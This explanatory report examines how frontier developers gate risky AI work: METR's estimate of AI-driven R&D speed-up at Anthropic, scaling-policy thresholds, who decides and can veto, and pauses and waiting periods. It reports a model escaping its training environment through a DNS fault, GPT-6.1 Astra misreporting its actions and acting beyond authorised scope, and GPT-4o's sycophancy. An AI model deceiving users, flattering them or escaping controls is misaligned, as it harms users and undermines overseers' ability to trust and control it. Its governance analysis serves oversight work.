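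| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The same index, with those models |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions about how difficult the tasks are |
| METR's analysis with other companies' models | 1.4 | A wider set of models |

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty. METR found that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The speed-up may also be overstated, because the baseline is Anthropic's progress before late 2025, which may have been unusually slow. If that progress was a fifth below its normal rate, for example, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

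METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate is that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

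In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave these answers very little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers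 how to go faster. Both concerns are real, but the public can see little of the evidence behind a number that matters for policy.

### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

Anthropic's September finding and METR's November finding can both be true, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic was looking for a sustained doubling attributable to AI, while METR estimated the total speed-up from all causes. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would bring it to

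$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)=1.72.$$

By this simple calculation, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 for AI's share alone to be a doubling. When METR added the newest unreleased models, its estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9, and a lasting change in the trend looked more likely than a one-off jump.

But this doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. The policy requires the pace to double and automation to be a plausible cause of much of the increase, but AI alone doesn't have to double the pace. METR's estimate of 80 per cent easily meets the condition about the cause. It is still unclear whether the total has reached two, measured against the right baseline, because the estimate is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

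After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had apparently already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about the date, finding it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. The review agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

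The two versions of Anthropic's August report conflict more sharply. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with an estimate just below two, but it doesn't show how close to two the estimate was or how uncertain. With a single yes-or-no threshold, a difference much smaller than the measurement error can change the answer a developer reports publicly. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its estimate with a range and saying in advance how likely a crossing must be before it acts.

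### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans that the company intends to carry out regardless of what others do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

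Anthropic now commits to delaying development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated R&D threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
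- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until it matches their overall protection.

In April, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. It promises to "strongly consider" doing so but does not commit to it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change. The company had hoped that a model clearly crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to resolve this, but such studies take so long that more powerful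 models are available by the time they finish. Governments were also slow to act. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for a single company to implement, and Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

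Changing a commitment before it has to be met has some merit. Anthropic could have kept its old commitment and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it argues that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. A company that leaves a commitment in place while expecting to break it under pressure also gives outsiders false reassurance.

However, the new conditions will rarely apply, because both require good evidence about competitors' unreleased models. METR needed 11 weeks inside one company to estimate that company's speed-up, and its estimate was still uncertain by more than a factor of two. Anthropic has no comparable access to its rivals. The promise to delay if in the lead also stops applying when the leading developers are close together, which is when a race is most dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements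 if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has such a clause, each can cite another's conduct as a reason to continue.

The November determination therefore doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. It also might not trigger the external review that the policy requires for heavily redacted risk reports on highly capable models. Anthropic bases the determination on models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable.

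### Whether OpenAI's Critical line comes too late

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The leading indicator is a superhuman AI research scientist, and the lagging indicator is a fivefold speed-up in AI progress sustained for several months. Critics object that by the time the speed-up has lasted that long, the company has already made years' worth of progress, and that OpenAI itself judges whether the speed-up has occurred.

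If AI progress ran at five times its 2024 pace, each month would bring as much progress as five months did in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long a new model generation would then take.

| Time at fivefold speed | Progress at the 2024 pace | New generations, at four weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | About 3 |
| 4 months | 20 months | About 4 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6 or 7 |

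"Years' worth" is thus an exaggeration if "several" means three months, but accurate if it means six. The table also leaves out the time it takes to reach fivefold speed. Suppose a company starts at double the old pace, roughly where METR puts Anthropic, and accelerates steadily to five times that pace over a year. That year brings about three and a half years' worth of progress, and another four months at fivefold speed add 20 months' worth. The company therefore reaches the threshold after 16 months, having made more than five years' worth of progress. Several generations of models would have helped build their successors before the rule required a halt.

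A defender of the line could reply that the waiting time prevents false alarms. Two releases might come close together by chance, or a large new data centre might speed up one generation without any help from AI. The High threshold would also probably apply long before then, although it requires only better security. An AI system that qualified as a superhuman research scientist could also trigger a halt earlier, without any waiting time. This last point is the best answer to the criticism, but it depends on having a test for such a system. Research involves choosing problems as well as solving them, and a company under pressure to continue can always point to some part of the job that its model does badly. If the evidence about research ability were disputed and OpenAI had to rely on the speed-up instead, the halt would come late.

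Anthropic's threshold is more sensitive, but it didn't give much warning either. By METR's main estimate, the company had made about two years' worth of progress in the year before its November determination. Including expected progress allows an earlier decision in principle, but only if the company is willing to act on a forecast. In August, it was still saying publicly that the threshold had not been met.

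A developer could avoid part of the delay by setting a limit on accumulated extra progress instead of waiting for a high speed to last. If $s(t)$ is the pace relative to the baseline, with time in months, it would stop and review its safeguards once

$$\int_0^T \bigl(s(t)-1\bigr)\,dt \ge 6.$$

This rule allows six months' worth of progress beyond the normal amount before a review. At double speed, the review would come after six months, and at fivefold speed after six weeks. A slow acceleration would also trigger a review eventually, even if it never reached OpenAI's threshold. But the rule would need a reliable estimate of $s(t)$, because an error in the baseline would accumulate over time. If the true baseline were 30 per cent higher than assumed, a company with no real acceleration would trigger a review every 20 months. That might be acceptable for a review, but probably not for a long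 halt.

Even with a formula, however, developers still judge for themselves whether their models have crossed the threshold. According to METR, Anthropic's models may have crossed it by 15 July. If they did, almost four months passed before the company announced it, which at double speed is nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. METR can't show that this happened, partly because the data are ambiguous. But Anthropic both decided whether the threshold had been met and controlled the publication of the evidence, so outsiders couldn't have established the date themselves.

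## Who owns the decision and who can overrule it

Every gate decision involves four roles: someone gathers evidence, someone recommends, someone decides, and someone can stop or reverse the decision. A carefully written threshold doesn't help much if one person fills all four roles or nobody knows who decides. The evidence on these roles comes from frontier developers' policies, which concern whole models and AI that speeds up AI research, and from one ordinary product update that went wrong. None of it concerns agents that edit themselves, but such agents need the same four roles.

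### The roles at three developers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, and other staff look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. A report from December 2026 names Sam McCandlish as the officer. The two must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but only after approving the report.

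The board and the Trust must give their own approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. This exception is sensible because a company in a race will be tempted to argue that its own model adds little risk. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays "a major role", or what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

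The officer also approves individual models as needed, while risk reports appear only every three to six months. The officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints about violations. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and a complaint about the officer must also be able to reach a board member. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from 2023, describes an officer who ensures compliance and reports to the Trust. The present officer is also one of the two people whose decisions need checking.

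Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by stalling. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision.

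This is a clearer power to overrule than Anthropic's policy gives its board. But the leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so members who recommend against a launch the leadership wants depend on that same leadership for reappointment. These arrangements may change as OpenAI rewrites its safety rules. Job titles are also a poor guide to who decides. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that he was appointed Head of Preparedness, a post with no part in the framework's decision procedure.

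Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer, leaving the decision on a safety case to the appropriate corporate governance function. The February 2025 version listed three internal councils as examples of who might approve a response plan, but named no individual.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence | Internal experts | Staff who test models and safeguards | Internal evaluators |
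| Recommends | Nobody formally, though staff comment on the draft | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
| Can stop or reverse | Board and Trust, by withholding approval in one special case | The board's safety committee | Not specified |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, thezvi counts these veto points among the few commitments that matter. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company. The board must approve any change, but it only has to consult the Trust.

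### The sycophancy release

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a sign-off that went wrong. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The shop's agent faces the same danger when it rewrites its instructions to please customers.

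Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times gave a somewhat different account in November 2025, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and that staff had discussed sycophancy before the launch.

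OpenAI chose to launch based on good numbers despite its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its account uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who weighed the two kinds of evidence or whether anyone had the authority to block the launch based on the testers' concerns.

The update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

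The Safety Advisory Group would probably not have prevented the release. OpenAI's framework, updated ten days earlier, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while other policies cover persuasion. The process with the clearest roles therefore did not apply to a change in the model's manner, and it almost certainly would not apply to a self-editing support agent. In principle, a "significant new feature" can bring an existing model back under review, but only if the change has a plausible chance of taking the model past a capability threshold.

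OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block one. It would act on testers' judgment even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback, and announce even small updates.

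There is some evidence that OpenAI has kept these promises. The GPT-5 system card, released in August 2025, includes results on sycophancy. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, so behaviour can evidently block a launch. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published who approved each model's behaviour or how often testers' objections prevailed. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the company follows the rule for ordinary updates, where the April failure occurred.

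### What outside assessors can do

Anthropic's policy requires external reviews of heavily redacted risk reports on highly capable models, and the Trust can request a review of any other risk report. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their disagreements.

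However, the review comes after the chief executive and the officer have decided. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes to complete reviews before the board sees the report, but hasn't promised to. A separate yearly review checks only whether the company followed its own procedures, so a poor decision that followed them would pass.

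In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR a more permanent presence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture details.

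Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

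Three weeks later, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up under looser terms, having agreed that Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. A better test of the new terms will be a report that Anthropic dislikes and can redact only within the agreed categories.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, but would still rather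 have them than not. A more important weakness for a gate is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop, whereas METR can only publish.

Outside assessment is becoming more common. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the auditor reports to that committee rather than to the managers whose decisions it examines, unfavorable findings are more likely to reach someone who can act on them. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

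These arrangements improve the evidence and make a bad decision more embarrassing, but the company still decides. Anthropic has made two proposals that would go further, neither yet adopted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), the company's head of federal affairs explains that its draft bill would let the American Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Critics think the draft sets too high a bar for blocking a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive proposes making auditing and embedded evaluators part of federal law.

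### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use as well as public release. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and how their internal governance ensures that they do both. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection.

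The law lets each company decide who signs off. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought it much closer to California's approach, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law appears to require one named person to approve internal use.

A company's best-known safety policy may also not be the legally binding one. Anthropic meets requirements such as California's through separate compliance frameworks, so its promise that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves models may be only voluntary. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* cites critics of this arrangement, including the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who argues that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

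Both laws apply only to developers of the largest models, so an online shop that rents a model has no duties under them and has to assign the roles itself.

### The case for and against a single owner

A single named owner can't assume that someone else has checked. If OpenAI had named one person in writing before the April launch to answer for the model's behaviour, that person would have had a reason to ask the testers what felt off. An owner with a named deputy can also suspend a feature within minutes when a monitor raises an alert at night, whereas a committee may need until morning to meet.

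Commercial pressure is the main argument against a single owner, particularly when the owner is the chief executive. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to KTVU. In its prospectus, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The chief executive has to reassure those investors and is also one of the two people who approve the risk report.

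The difficulty of saying no is a good reason to involve the chief executive in the launch decision, but it doesn't explain why nobody else should be able to stop the launch. A defender of giving the chief executive sole authority could argue that only they can withstand the consequences of refusing. A junior safety officer with a formal veto may be pressured to use it rarely, and may lack the standing to hold up a product that half the company is waiting for.

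One person can also be wrong, and a second signature helps less than it seems to. Suppose an owner approves one in five of the features that should be stopped. If a second approver makes errors equally often and independently, both will approve only 4 per cent of the bad features. If half of the owner's errors instead come from a gap in the evidence that would mislead anyone who read it, both will approve about 11 per cent. In April 2025, a second executive who read the same test results would have seen no measurement of sycophancy either. The second person should gather some evidence separately or at least talk to the testers.

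A better arrangement lets one person approve a proposal and several people veto it. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs come close to this, since the leaders of the training answer for the result and each senior reviewer has a veto. Vetoes also block good proposals. If each of five reviewers blocks one good proposal in ten, independently of the others, only 59 per cent of good proposals get through. That is tolerable for a feature that saves a shop some work, because the shop can improve the proposal and try again, but it might not be for an urgent security repair. A veto should therefore come with a written reason and a date by which somebody reviews it.

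### Who should own the support agent's gate

The shop's product manager probably has a conflict of interest in deciding whether the agent may edit its own instructions, despite being the obvious candidate. The product manager knows the agent best, wants the feature and can arrange the tests. But the shop probably judges product managers by how many conversations the agent resolves without staff, how customers rate it and whether features arrive on time. An agent that learns to grant undeserved refunds would resolve more conversations and get better ratings, while the losses would fall on the finance team's budget. A no-go decision would delay the feature. The product manager would also be judging evidence that the product team had produced.

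The service manager is a better owner because they are already responsible for refunds, complaints and the staff who take over difficult cases. But the service manager isn't neutral either, because an agent that resolves more cases relieves an overworked team. Someone from finance should therefore be able to overrule an approval.

| Role | Who fills it | What that person may not do |
|---|---|---|
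| Gathers evidence | The product manager and the engineers | Choose the refusal tests or change the pass marks |
| Recommends | A tester from outside the product team | Report to the product manager |
| Decides | The service manager | Approve the feature without a written recommendation |
| Can stop it | Any member of the support staff on duty | Switch it back on |
| Can reverse the decision | The finance manager | Enable the feature without the service manager |

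Support staff should be able to suspend self-editing without proving that anything is wrong. They read the conversations, as OpenAI's expert testers did, and may notice a change in tone before any score changes. Suspension disrupts little because the agent can keep answering customers with the last approved instruction file. If staff suspend the feature so often that it never runs for a full week, the service manager has to find out whether the problem is with the agent or the suspension rule.

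Software can run the acceptance gate, so the service manager doesn't need to read every nightly rewrite. But the service manager still answers for what the gate lets through, and should approve its tests and limits. The record of each decision to enable self-editing should name the owner and include the evidence, the tester's recommendation and any objection the owner overruled. If the service manager leaves, the successor should sign the decision or switch self-editing off. Otherwise the agent will keep editing itself on the authority of someone who no longer works there.

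In a very small shop, one person may fill all these roles. The owner can still write down the pass marks before seeing any results and ask an outsider, such as the shop's accountant, to read a sample of refund conversations. If nobody else has time to do this, the agent can suggest changes to its instructions for the owner to make by hand.

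## Waiting periods, pauses and withheld releases

A decision owner who isn't ready to approve something still has to decide what stops and what would let it restart. In 2026, frontier developers held back work or models in three ways. A waiting period delays every new model for a fixed time, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A pause stops work already under way because of an incident or a warning sign. A withheld release keeps a model from the public because it did badly in tests.

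| | Waiting period | Pause | Withheld release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new model exists | An incident or a warning sign | Poor test results |
| Scope | One use of the model, such as research on its successors | Training, testing or internal use | Release to the public |
| Length | Fixed in advance | Open | Open, or permanent for that version |
| Condition for resuming | The period ends | The developer has better safeguards | A repaired version passes |

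Waiting periods, pauses and withheld releases hardly overlap in what they restrict. A company can sell a model to customers during its waiting period, and it can use a withheld model in its own research. The cases below all concern frontier models and AI that speeds up AI research, not agents that edit themselves.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Amodei announced Anthropic's waiting period in his essay of 30 November 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to develop future models. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He may lengthen the wait over time,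 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Without such a rule, a company could set a new model to work on its successor the day training ends, before anyone has studied it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. Older models can keep helping with research during the wait.

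Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an earlier, shorter hold, a 24-hour alignment review before staff could widely use an early version of the model. That hold covered more than the 14-day rule because it delayed general internal use and not only research on new models. It was also for a particular review, whereas the 14-day rule doesn't require any particular finding before the model starts work.

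### The proposal for 60 to 90 days in law

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Safety work would again be exempt.

Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Developers have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, models could build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. A waiting period draws a line between the two without requiring a list of the research tasks that AI is allowed to do.

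In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that extra time is useful now because current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from studying them.

The practical length of these waits depends on how quickly one frontier model follows another. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and the more powerful Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so its two updates took 153 days, an average of about 77 days each. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

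| Gap | Length | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 48 days | 29% | 125% | 188% |
| Average between versions of Fable | 77 days | 18% | 78% | 118% |
| Between American companies, if "a few months" means three | 90 days | 16% | 67% | 100% |
| American lead over Chinese models | 6 to 12 months | 4–8% | 16–33% | 25–49% |

Launch dates are only a rough guide, because the wait starts when training ends and developers work on several models at once. Still, a 14-day wait fits easily into all these gaps, while a 90-day wait is longer than some of them. If a company finished a new model every 48 days and each had to wait 90 days, it would always have one or two models on hold, and its research would depend on older ones.

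The wait would delay progress by less than these percentages might suggest. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which models the automation of AI research, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with very uncertain results. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the policy starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If Lifland is even roughly right, the proposed wait would provide only a small part of that time.

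### Anthropic's delayed training

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The delay let Anthropic assign more staff to security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

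This resembles an operator's decision not to start a trial until the locks are ready. It isn't a waiting period, because it applies to one model and wasn't triggered by an incident or a failed test.

Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can prepare a better training run. He estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it with every model while AI takes over more of the research. The delay may still be worthwhile for its effect on security, which his estimate doesn't measure.

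Outsiders can't check the delay directly because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. However, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic moved something.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause therefore depends on the safeguards around the models, not on a failed test of any one model.

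### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work with Astra, an unreleased model, because of a test result. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The pause covered internal work with Astra that didn't already meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the weights, and additional monitoring.

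A broader pause followed the Hugging Face incident. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 18 August, the company announced that it had halted, for two weeks, reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Customers began getting access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

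On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a model in training got out through the DNS fault and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause affected use as well as development. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. It doesn't appear to have announced that this work has resumed.

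### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, since it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at "scope authorization", which means staying within the task a user has approved. It would go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

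Comparing the model with its predecessor was sensible, because customers who already had GPT-6 Astra would have received a less trustworthy replacement. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the scores or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or whether a smaller one would have been acceptable.

The September training pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model and build later versions from it. This makes sense if the faults arose in training after the base model. But if the base model contributes to them, they could return in the next version, so OpenAI would need to repeat the two groups of tests.

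### What should be in place before work resumes

OpenAI's condition of 7 August is the most useful of these for another operator, because staff could check each activity against a list of controls. Its September condition depends on the company's confidence, and Anthropic's depends on Anthropic being satisfied with its own progress, but neither specifies what evidence would be enough. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training, published a few days after the September pause, would be a natural basis for a more precise condition.

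Even a precise list doesn't guarantee that the controls work. The August list included restricted network access, but the September model still got out. An operator should therefore require a test of each control before restarting, including attempts to get around it by routes unrelated to the last incident.

A quiet period is weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose the shop's self-editing agent makes one dangerous rewrite every 200 nights on average, and the shop pauses the feature after one of them. If the repair did nothing at all, the chance of seeing no dangerous rewrite in the next 200 nights would still be

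$$\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{200}\approx 37\text{ per cent}.$$

The shop would need about 600 nights without a failure to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. It can learn more by recreating the failure in a sealed copy. If the old version fails repeatedly on the same cases and the repaired one doesn't, that is good reason to think the repair addressed the cause.

Like a veto, an open-ended pause needs a written reason and a review date. Otherwise it may end because people have grown tired of it, or last long after the problem is solved.

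### Whether a fixed number of days proves anything

A 14-day waiting period gives people time to examine a model, but waiting does not itself make the model safer. A company could comply with the rule without examining the model at all.

The wait gives testers a chance to find faults. Suppose they have the same chance of finding a serious fault each day and would take 30 days on average. They would have about a 37 per cent chance of finding it within 14 days, 86 per cent within 60 days and 95 per cent within 90 days. By this simple calculation, the first 60 days are much more useful than the next 30. But a fault that appears only when the model does AI research might not show up at all, because the model can't be used for that during the wait.

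To address this, Amodei's law would also require outside testing, and a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. The wait would then be a minimum, which the agency could extend if the assessment raised concerns. A fixed minimum also has an advantage over a capability threshold, because people can't shorten it by arguing that the evidence is ambiguous.

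Companies can still argue about which models a waiting period covers. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so a company could divide one large advance into several small ones and claim that none of them counts. It could also use a nearly finished version for research before training officially ends. A rule could prevent companies from dividing advances this way by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait, so that small advances would be counted together.

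Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks whether it keeps to the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. The embedded evaluators could do this fairly easily if Anthropic gave them the logs, because checking dates and access records is much simpler than judging whether a model is safe.

The rule would need changes for a system that revises itself constantly. At its usual pace, Cursor's coding model would go through about 67 versions in 14 days. The shop could instead use a new instruction file to serve customers while an older, well-tested version of the agent keeps writing the nightly revisions. That would keep a fault in the new file from immediately affecting the next one.

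### Safety work that makes models more capable

Some exempt research will also help to build better models. For example, fixing a loophole that a new model finds in a training task makes cheating harder, and may also help the next model learn to do the task properly. A company under pressure could exempt a lot of ordinary research by describing it as work on reliability.

Removing the exemption would be worse, because the waiting period would then achieve little except delay. People have to use a model to study it, and they may also need it to look for weaknesses in the company's security.

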